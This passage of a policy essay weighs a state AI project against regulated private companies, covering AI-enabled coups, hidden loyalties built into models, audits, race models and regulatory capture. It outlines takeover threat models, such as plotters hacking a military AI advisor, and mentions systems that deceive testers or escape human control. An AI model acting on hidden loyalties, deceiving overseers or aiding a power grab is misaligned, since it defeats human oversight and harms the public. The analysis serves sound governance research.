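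A head of state begins with lawful authority and many supporters, and can present each step toward seizing power as legitimate, but usually lacks control over how companies train their models. Generals have weapons and troops but no legal claim to govern. AI could help them persuade the rest of the army that a coup has already succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few plotters hack it to send them all a message at once that the coup has broad support. Coup plotters have long used captured radio stations for this purpose, but the officers in this scenario are already used to trusting the AI system.

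A company executive would have the best AI from the start but lack almost everything else needed to seize power. No company earns even 1% of the world's income, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. An executive could not openly command soldiers, and so would have to rely on hidden loyalties, hacking or a secret arsenal. Filan asked whether arms manufacturers, whose weapons armies depend on, had ever staged a coup. Davidson knew of no case. He explained that the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the army and committed to the rule of law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company with a monopoly on frontier AI would not need to conspire with other companies.

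Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining at least two uncertain steps with a chance of roughly 40% each, and then wondered whether it should be higher. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These estimates are one person's guesses, partly fed through a simple model, and the reasons behind them deserve more attention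 than the numbers.

The risk that a few people could use AI to seize power is also the best argument against nationalisation. The US government now controls the army, while a few companies control the most advanced AI. The government can prosecute or break up a company that becomes a threat, and a company can refuse a president, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. State ownership would give the government both the army and the AI. The developer could no longer refuse, and judges and legislators who wanted to resist would have no comparable AI of their own. No domestic body has the power over a national government that the government has over a company. Courts and elections constrain it, but they depend on officials to carry out rulings and count votes, and AI could replace those officials.

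Even a government that never abused this combination would leave everyone else at its mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In practice, people with roughly equal power also have to bargain with one another, listen to criticism and keep their allies happy, which restrains many who would otherwise behave badly. An official who no longer needs anyone's cooperation loses that restraint, however decent he or she was on taking office.

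But private ownership keeps the two kinds of power apart only as long as the companies remain independent. The two largest risks on nonplus's list are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The second requires no nationalisation, because a president with a friendly chief executive could get the same loyal systems through an ordinary contract.

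The people who developed this argument also do not conclude that companies should police themselves. Davidson told Filan that a very carefully designed state project might be safer than the status quo, because so little now constrains the laboratories or a president who demands unrestricted models from them. He thought that several private projects under strict regulation would be safer still, a comparison he and Hadshar have made at length elsewhere. The position under study rejects state control because of the risks he describes, but it omits the strict regulation of private projects that he favors.

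### Refusal by design, audits and shared access

The most important safeguard would be to train AI systems to obey the law and reject illegal orders, which would restore refusal as a check. In the election example, the models asked to draft the legal opinion and plan the operation would refuse, and so would the robots. Forethought also proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large groups of machines could require orders from several officials acting together, or each small group could answer to a different officer, as platoons do now. Autonomous weapons might also have a simple off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement, and a strict rule against firing on the country's own citizens.

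Training a model to obey the law is difficult because people disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. Developers could train the model to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writers too much power. They could train it to follow the rulings of a committee or a supreme court, but its members could then stage the coup themselves. If the model interprets the text for itself, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought's best idea is to test models on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone relies on them, which would help but would not settle who is right.

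Filan objected more fundamentally that a country can also follow its laws too strictly. The United States exists because colonists broke British law. If California tried to secede illegally with wide public support, a human army might hesitate, but an automated army would do what somebody had programmed it to do years before. Davidson agreed that no way of programming it would be neutral. Hall has a related worry, that if private companies decide which government requests their models will accept, unelected executives are overruling elected officials. Legislatures could write the rules on refusal instead, but one controlled by the president's party might write them badly.

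Independent audits are the main safeguard against hidden loyalties. Auditors would need access to a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the code and records of how the company made it. A company can make audits easier by splitting development among teams so that no one person controls every stage, and by storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that later tampering is easy to detect. These controls have to apply to the chief executive, who is the person most likely to build in a hidden loyalty and the one best able to demand an exception.

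Auditors may still miss a hidden loyalty in a company's AI if that AI is much more capable than their own. A second developer of similar ability would help, since each could examine the other's models. Davidson imagined military robots that one company's AI steers and another company's AI can shut down. This safeguard works only if the companies have not copied from the same source and do not collude.

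Sharing access is the remedy for exclusive control. Cotra would require companies to sell any model that they use internally, so that they could not keep a secret advantage. But a model good enough to threaten a government may also be good enough to help a terrorist. Forethought would therefore let the public have AI that is good at political strategy, but give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. It would also have several government bodies supervise weapons research, and would keep both main parties in the legislature informed of what the executive branch could do. Cotra prefers these kinds of rules to keeping several companies level, because a close race leaves less time for safety work. She adds that a third party would have to check compliance.

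Most of these safeguards are poorly suited to self-regulation. A company can adopt good rules, but the person who most needs to be restrained can usually change them. Outside auditors with guaranteed access, limits on military command and duties to inform the legislature all need the force of law, but none of them requires the state to own a company.

### How plausible is it?

The scenario assumes AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and several writers doubt that rulers will soon be able to do without people. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that a dictator who automates the state will come to depend on the few engineers who maintain its systems. Their work is too technical for the ruler to check, so they could delay a warning or hide a rebellion without being noticed. The two call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guards who eventually sold the throne.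 Countries that rent their AI from abroad are even more vulnerable, since the foreign supplier or its government can cut them off.

Surveillance is also only a partial substitute for loyal staff. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a regime that can see dissent still needs enforcers to suppress it, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the same journal, adds that every system for predicting unrest needs a threshold. Officials who set it low punish many harmless people and provoke a backlash, while those who set it high miss real threats. Gunitsky describes a Chinese anti-corruption system that searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials. The bureaucrats it was watching resisted so strongly that local governments began to abandon it in 2019.

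These are good reasons to doubt that today's AI makes a dictator secure, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger from later systems, because they depend on people still having to maintain the software and make the arrests. If AI can maintain itself and control robots, a dictator will no longer need technicians who might turn on him or police who might disobey.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. Steckler is writing about rogue AI. The argument also applies to a company executive who has to defeat an army, but much less to a president, who already commands one.

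Another objection is that the danger is real but the response to it could make it worse. A leader who believes that a rival is about to use AI to seize power has a strong motive to do it first. The leader could put allies in charge of the laboratories "to prevent a coup", or speed up the race with China so that the right side wins, and supporters would see both as safeguards. One way to tell a safeguard from a pretext is whether it also binds the person proposing it. For example, a president who wants auditors in every AI company but none in the Pentagon is seeking control over others' AI without accepting checks on the government's own.

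Forethought hopes that leaders will agree to such limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to abuse advanced AI. This hope is reasonable if the technology is decades away. But if it arrives within a single presidential term, the incumbent and the heads of the leading companies already know that they are the most likely to be in that position, so they have less reason than anyone else to accept limits.

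## Whether one state project would be safer than several companies

If private companies are likely to lose control of their AI systems and a single government project would keep control, it might be worth accepting some extra risk that a president would misuse advanced AI to rule as a tyrant. The position under study rejects this trade-off on the ground that state control would not make AI any safer and might make it less safe.

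### The safety case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, and that the leading laboratories would more or less willingly merge into it. He envisioned an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the researchers would not have to become civil servants.

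Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect that file once stealing it becomes the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protection would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed rooms, and guards around the data centres, some of which only a government can provide. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a similar conclusion from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. A careful developer's precautions do little after a theft, because the thief can run the model without them.

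A state project might also have more time. A country several months ahead of its rivals could use some of that lead for safety work. A single project can decide to wait, whereas competing companies can do so only if they all slow down together. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve this, because he expects the decisive period to last about a year, with the situation changing every week and officials making hard choices on ambiguous evidence.

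He also thinks that a chief executive should not be making those choices. In response to fears about state power, he argues that countries keep nuclear weapons in check through courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by giving private companies their own arsenals. These checks have lasted for centuries, he says, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a good reply for today's military but a weaker one for a military run by AI, since the generals' refusal is one of the checks that AI could remove.

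The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* emphasizes coordination more. The heads of the leading companies would confidentially disclose their plans and develop shared safety protocols. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a careful state project would need, without taking a position on whether one should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. Both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. An engineer with a safety concern could raise it anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project that wasn't cautious enough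 might damage national security more than the status quo does. Most of these measures would also work inside a private company if a regulator required them.

Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would be competent. He recalls that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding for his work on uranium and then received only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed that officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. But Aschenbrenner claims that private companies would do worse. This is the kind of comparison Demsetz asked for, although Aschenbrenner says much more about the companies' failings than about how a government project would avoid its own.

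### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the idea that fewer developers would be safer. It models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

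A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is large, the more capable team usually wins, so skipping precautions helps very little.

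The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety by 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × *s*.
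- Half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it 0.005.

A team gains more than it loses by cutting precautions whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams therefore keep cutting them until *s* falls to 0.5, and the first powerful AI causes a disaster half the time. Both would have been better off staying at full safety, where each would have had an even chance of a success worth 1.

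With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
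|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster then falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

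The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If every team knows everyone's capability, a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This can be more or less dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

The formulas apply to two or more teams. In the model, a lone team wins whatever it does, so it gives up no safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. This is the simplest argument for a single project, but it wrongly assumes, as the model does, that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Real developers do not yet know how to make a superhuman system safe at any speed, so a project with no rivals could still fail.

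An American state project would also have a rival in China. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. In an invented example, if three American companies and one Chinese company race with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the American companies merge and nothing else changes, only two teams remain and the danger disappears. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a contest between two governments, and each comes to see the other's victory as no better than a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the chance of disaster returns to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended both merging teams and building trust between them, and in this example the loss of trust cancels the benefit of the merger.

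### Slowing down without merging

Two economic models from autumn 2026 suggest other ways to slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a company races. Arriving sooner improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

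Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates of the real risk, so the reasoning is more useful than the percentages. Companies race harder when there are more of them, as in the 2013 model. But nearly all the benefit comes from binding every company to the same pace, which can be done without merging them. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. An agreement that doesn't limit speed doesn't help much either. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, though the audits could still lower the risk.

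Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies would restrain themselves without any government. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels they may either race or pace themselves, and if the risk is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and they can pace themselves. This is some reason for optimism about self-regulation, but only if the companies recognise that the danger is high.

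Restraint becomes harder in this model if companies can hide what they have built, because a cheat can open up a larger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 finding that ignorance is safer seems to contradict this, but Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team can use information to judge how close its rivals are but not to catch anyone breaking a deal. A real race lasts for years and gives competitors many chances to respond, so the 2026 model is the better guide here. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a secret state project would make it harder for the two countries to slow down together.

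### One Western project compared with several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements on racing, security and power in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain companies that stayed separate. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies examine one another's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

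The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a longer lead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. But China might respond by centralising its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. Even with a longer lead, a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop. Other states might start racing too, which is partly why Belfield prefers a project that the United States shares with its allies.

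Belfield thinks a national project might be the most secure option, followed by an allied project and then companies. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's security experts. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. They therefore think centralisation is more likely to keep AI from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

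One reply is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three companies has a 10% chance of losing its best model to a thief in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one company loses its model is then 27%. To bring that combined risk down to 10%, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5%. A government protecting three companies therefore has to protect each one better than it would a single project to achieve the same overall security. The argument is somewhat weaker if the least secure company is also well behind the others, because the thief then gets an older kind of model.

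Each additional project also adds a chance of building a system that escapes human control, and one escape might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Several careful companies could therefore be more dangerous than one careful project, even if none of them were racing. The added risk is smaller if the companies all use the same methods, because if those methods are unsound, a single project using them would probably fail as well.

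For Hadshar and Davidson, the deciding consideration is power. Without competitors, the project would have more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can give one project far more attention than five. Rules could offset some of this. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a state monopoly that refused to sell its best product would not lose customers to a rival, as a company would. It would only be breaking a rule, which the government could change.

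Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain about this and says readers should not be confident of the benefits. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. It also suggests a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and competing companies would then turn the results into products.

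### Training advanced AI in secret

The security that makes a state project attractive would also keep most people from knowing what it was doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later led the AI Futures Project, argued in April 2025 that training advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, a criticism he aimed at private companies as much as governments. He expected a developer that had automated its own research to keep its best systems to itself, so that only its leaders, some staff and a few officials would know what the systems could do.

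Running a state project in secret is unsafe because only a small group of researchers could check whether the AI was under control. Most of the world's experts would work elsewhere and could neither examine the warning signs nor suggest a remedy. The insiders would have staked their careers on the project and would be under pressure to believe it was going well. Secrecy is also unethical because the project would expose the public to enormous risks without asking them. It makes a seizure of power easier too, since the legislature could hardly object to decisions it did not know about.

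A developer can keep its weights and methods secret while telling outsiders what its systems can do and how they have misbehaved in tests, which limits how much openness helps rivals. For example, a government can announce that a model deceived its testers without giving China the model. In practice, classified programmes tend to hide both kinds of information, partly because rivals can learn from news of a success what is possible. Private companies also hide embarrassing results, but an employee who reveals them usually risks being fired or sued, while someone who leaks from a classified programme can go to prison.

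Hastings-Woodhouse's protected channels for dissent would make a secret project safer, as would a fast way to get warnings to the president and other senior officials. In 1959 the US government set up a system to send them urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system for warnings about dangerous AI would help a president who was willing to listen, but it would not help outside experts who might disagree with the president's advisers, and it would not reassure a foreign government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which would suffer further if each side classified its results.

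### Whether the state could run such a project

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a government could build frontier AI. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his column of the same name, which The Free Press published on 15 March 2026. According to the summary, Cowen accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb, but points out that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state controls far more of the economy. He adds that governments do not pay the tens of millions of dollars that leading researchers earn, and that they have a poor record with large, advanced software projects. He concludes that nationalisation would wreck the companies responsible for America's lead and hand that lead to its competitors.

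The point about pay applies most strongly to a project staffed by civil servants. Aschenbrenner's version largely avoids it, because a contractor can pay market salaries with public money, as arms manufacturers do. But some researchers would refuse to do military work or to accept constant surveillance and limits on their freedom to leave, whatever the salary. A critical commentary on *The national security case for public AI*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that the government cannot fix a shortage of skilled people just by spending more, and that it could not replicate what the whole AI industry has achieved together.

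Cowen's argument is about winning an arms race, but a slow project could still be safe. If a state monopoly took twice as long to reach superintelligence, safety researchers would have twice as long to prepare, so someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome the government's clumsiness. The delay would be dangerous if it let a less careful country take the lead, or if the safety researchers were among the people who left. A government that struggles to recruit good engineers will also struggle to recruit people who can tell whether a superhuman system is deceiving them.

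Cowen worries more about misuse than about incompetence. In the extract he posted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself". He gives the Vietnam War as an example of the harm the United States can do abroad. The two worries are compatible, since a government that is bad at building AI may still be effective at misusing AI that a contractor has built for it.

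### Whether public bodies obey safety rules

A state project could have excellent safety rules and still break them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) provides some of the best evidence on whether publicly owned organisations follow safety rules as well as private ones. Konisky and Teodoro expected public bodies to do worse. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public body has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Punishment is also less effective, because a fine on a public body falls on the public that the regulator is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply.

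They tested this on two American laws that apply to public and private facilities alike. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (about 11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (about 18%). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people (about 89% publicly owned). Their statistical models adjusted for the state, the year, past violations, and features of the facility and its neighbourhood, such as its size or type and local poverty.

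| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of water rules | About 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations of water rules | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a breach of air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
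| Fine for a breach of air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a breach of water rules | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The figures for how often facilities broke the rules are relative, and the absolute differences are small. Public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely than private ones to be in breach of air rules in a given year. A public water utility committed about 0.02 more health violations and 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than a similar private one. Monitoring violations are a better measure of management, because poor source water can cause health violations through no fault of the managers, but managers are usually responsible for failures to take samples or report results.

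When Konisky and Teodoro added every other facility that had to report to the federal government under the air law, public ownership was still associated with more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They thought this was probably because the wider group was so varied. Ownership was also not assigned at random. Public facilities are sometimes the provider of last resort and face harder conditions than their private counterparts, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for this.

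Most of the public bodies were also local. Small-town water utilities struggle to raise money, but a national AI project probably would not, since a Congress determined to beat China would pay for almost anything. Enforcing rules against a national project would be much harder, however. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to shut down the US Navy.

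Their example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, is closer to a state AI project. The Authority fought the application of environmental laws to its Tellico Dam. After it lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, Congress exempted the dam. A president's flagship AI project would have more powerful political backers than the dam had. The problem would be worse if the project supervised itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 warning by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

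This evidence supports the case against state ownership more than the case for self-regulation. Every private facility in the study had to obey the law, submit to a regulator and risk fines. The comparison therefore favours regulated private firms over regulated public bodies, and it did not cover firms that write their own rules. Konisky was cautious even about this narrower conclusion, saying in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation could be a solution but was not the only one. The alternatives include stronger incentives and more help for public agencies to comply.

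### How much safer a state project would have to be

A state project might lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson say this trade-off could overturn their conclusion, but they did not model it. A simple calculation shows how large the safety benefit would have to be to outweigh the added risk.

Let *L* be the chance of losing control. Let *S* be the chance that someone seizes power if people keep control. *S* assumes control because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Let *w* be how bad a seizure of power is compared with a loss of control, so that *w* = 1 means equally bad. The expected harm is *L* + (1 − *L*) × *w* × *S*. A state project and several companies are equally safe when this sum is the same for both.

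All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that with several companies the chance of losing control is 20% and the chance of a seizure of power is 5%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The expected harm is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. If a state project doubled the chance of a seizure to 10%, it would have to cut the chance of losing control by about 22%, to 15.6%, to keep the expected harm at 0.24. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points, always with a 5% chance of a seizure under several companies.

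| Chance of losing control with several companies | Seizure risk rises to 10%, equally bad | Seizure risk rises to 20%, equally bad | Seizure risk rises to 10%, half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible | Cut by 50%, to 2.5% |
| 10% | Cut by 50%, to 5% | Impossible | Cut by 24%, to 7.6% |
| 20% | Cut by 22%, to 15.6% | Cut by 75%, to 5% | Cut by 11%, to 17.9% |
| 50% | Cut by 6%, to 47.2% | Cut by 19%, to 40.6% | Cut by 3%, to 48.7% |

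"Impossible" means that the state project would do more harm than good even if it removed all risk of losing control.

Much of the disagreement over a state project comes from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10%, so a state project would have to reduce that risk dramatically to make up for even a modest increase in the danger of tyranny. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would need only a slight reduction, and could reasonably support a state project despite serious doubts about the government.

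The calculation leaves out war, misuse by terrorists and the loss of useful progress. It also treats an improvement as certain, although a badly run state project could raise both risks. It compares the project only with companies as they are now. If a common rule on speed and safety cut the companies' chance of losing control from 20% to 12% without making a seizure of power more likely, a state project that doubled the seizure risk would have to lower the chance of losing control to about 7% to break even, instead of 15.6%.

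## Political favour, capture and censorship under state control

Even a government that never attempts a coup or loses control of its AI could do harm by running it for ordinary political reasons. Ministers want to win elections and reward their supporters, and agencies want the industries they regulate to survive. Economists have studied these pressures for more than fifty years, mostly in industries such as road haulage and telephones, and many have concluded that regulators tend to end up serving the firms they oversee.

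### How a small industry outbids a large public

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike a company, the state can coerce people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes for its product or keep out new rivals. Stigler thought most industries would rather keep out rivals than take cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although he reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as much.

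The Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* uses an example to explain why voters put up with this. Suppose a rule takes $5 from each of a firm's one million customers and gives it to the firm. The firm gains $5 million, so it could spend $1 million lobbying for the rule and still profit. No customer would sensibly spend more than $5 to stop it, and even reading about the rule takes time worth more than that. If every customer gave 50 cents, they would have $500,000 to fight it, but each does better by letting the others pay. The case for public research grants rests on the same free-rider problem.

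Elections do not solve the problem, because people vote on many issues at once. In Stigler's account, a politician cannot hold office with only the support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards. Stigler also guessed that industries with few firms would invest more in lobbying. Frontier AI, with five to ten companies and more than a billion users, fits this description well.

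Stigler's evidence only partly supported his conclusion. He studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back this new competitor. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. But states with better roads also allowed heavier lorries, which suggests that officials considered road damage as well as lobbying. His study of occupational licensing gave weak results, as he acknowledged. An otherwise appreciative article in ProMarket, the magazine of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of his paper.

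Alfred Kahn, in *The Economics of Regulation*, described a kind of capture that requires no lobbying. A commission that decides which companies may serve the public, and at what price, is blamed if the service fails. Only the existing companies can provide that service, so the commission faces what Kahn called "never completely escapable pressure to protect the health of the companies it regulates". In 1968, for example, Florida's utility commission found that a telephone company's service was not good enough to justify the price increase the company wanted. The commission still granted 64% of the increase, because the company had finished 64% of its improvement programme and needed money for the rest.

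A government that relied on one AI company to defend its computer networks would be in a similar position. It could hardly suspend the company's licence over a safety violation if nobody else could do the work.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard American example of capture. Congress brought airline routes and fares under federal control in 1938, and the Board ran this system for four decades after it was set up in 1940. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, a large airline that wanted to fly a new route had to petition the Board, which considered whether the route needed more service. Stigler noted that regulators had allowed no new major airline to start between 1938 and 1971. *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian, 2022) describes how Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver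 and San Diego, and finally sued.

In 1975 Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings on the system, and the Board tried letting charter airlines compete and letting American Airlines cut fares by up to 45%. President Carter then appointed Kahn to chair the Board. Kahn concluded that capture was too entrenched to reform and worked with Congress to abolish the Board. A 1978 law ended its control of fares and routes, and it closed at the end of 1984. By some estimates, deregulation halved the average fare. Airlines also filled about 74% of their seats in 2003, up from 50% in the early 1970s.

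The Board did steady the industry after the war and bring flights to small cities that airlines might otherwise have ignored. It failed at economic regulation, meaning control over prices and over who may compete. When Congress abolished the Board, it kept federal safety rules, pilot certification and air traffic control, and flying became much safer in the following decades while fares fell. The Board's history is therefore a good argument against letting an AI regulator set prices or decide how many companies the market needs, but not against safety tests. Expensive tests can also keep out new firms, however.

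According to the biographical essay *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917–2010*, Kahn believed in weighing the costs of imperfect regulation against those of imperfect markets, much as Demsetz had recommended, rather than always leaving markets alone.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The airlines were private companies, so the Board's history shows little about state ownership. The closest precedent for a state monopoly on a dangerous technology is the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the laboratories and factories that had built the atomic bomb. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), the government owned every reactor and every plant that produced nuclear material, and the Commission controlled all technical information and research results. Private corporations ran the plants under contract, an arrangement close to the one Aschenbrenner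 imagines for AI. The Commission could also hire scientists outside civil-service rules.

The Commission did a great deal well, and its record is evidence that a state monopoly can innovate. It turned wartime laboratories, including those at Argonne and Oak Ridge, into national research centres that still exist. Its naval programme built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, and in 1957 the same technology went into the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Oak Ridge supplied radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry.

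But military work crowded out the peaceful uses of the atom that the Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, had hoped to develop. The Commission did not divide its budget about equally between weapons and peaceful uses until 1966. Fallout from a 1954 bomb test in its weapons programme also put several members of a Japanese fishing crew in hospital.

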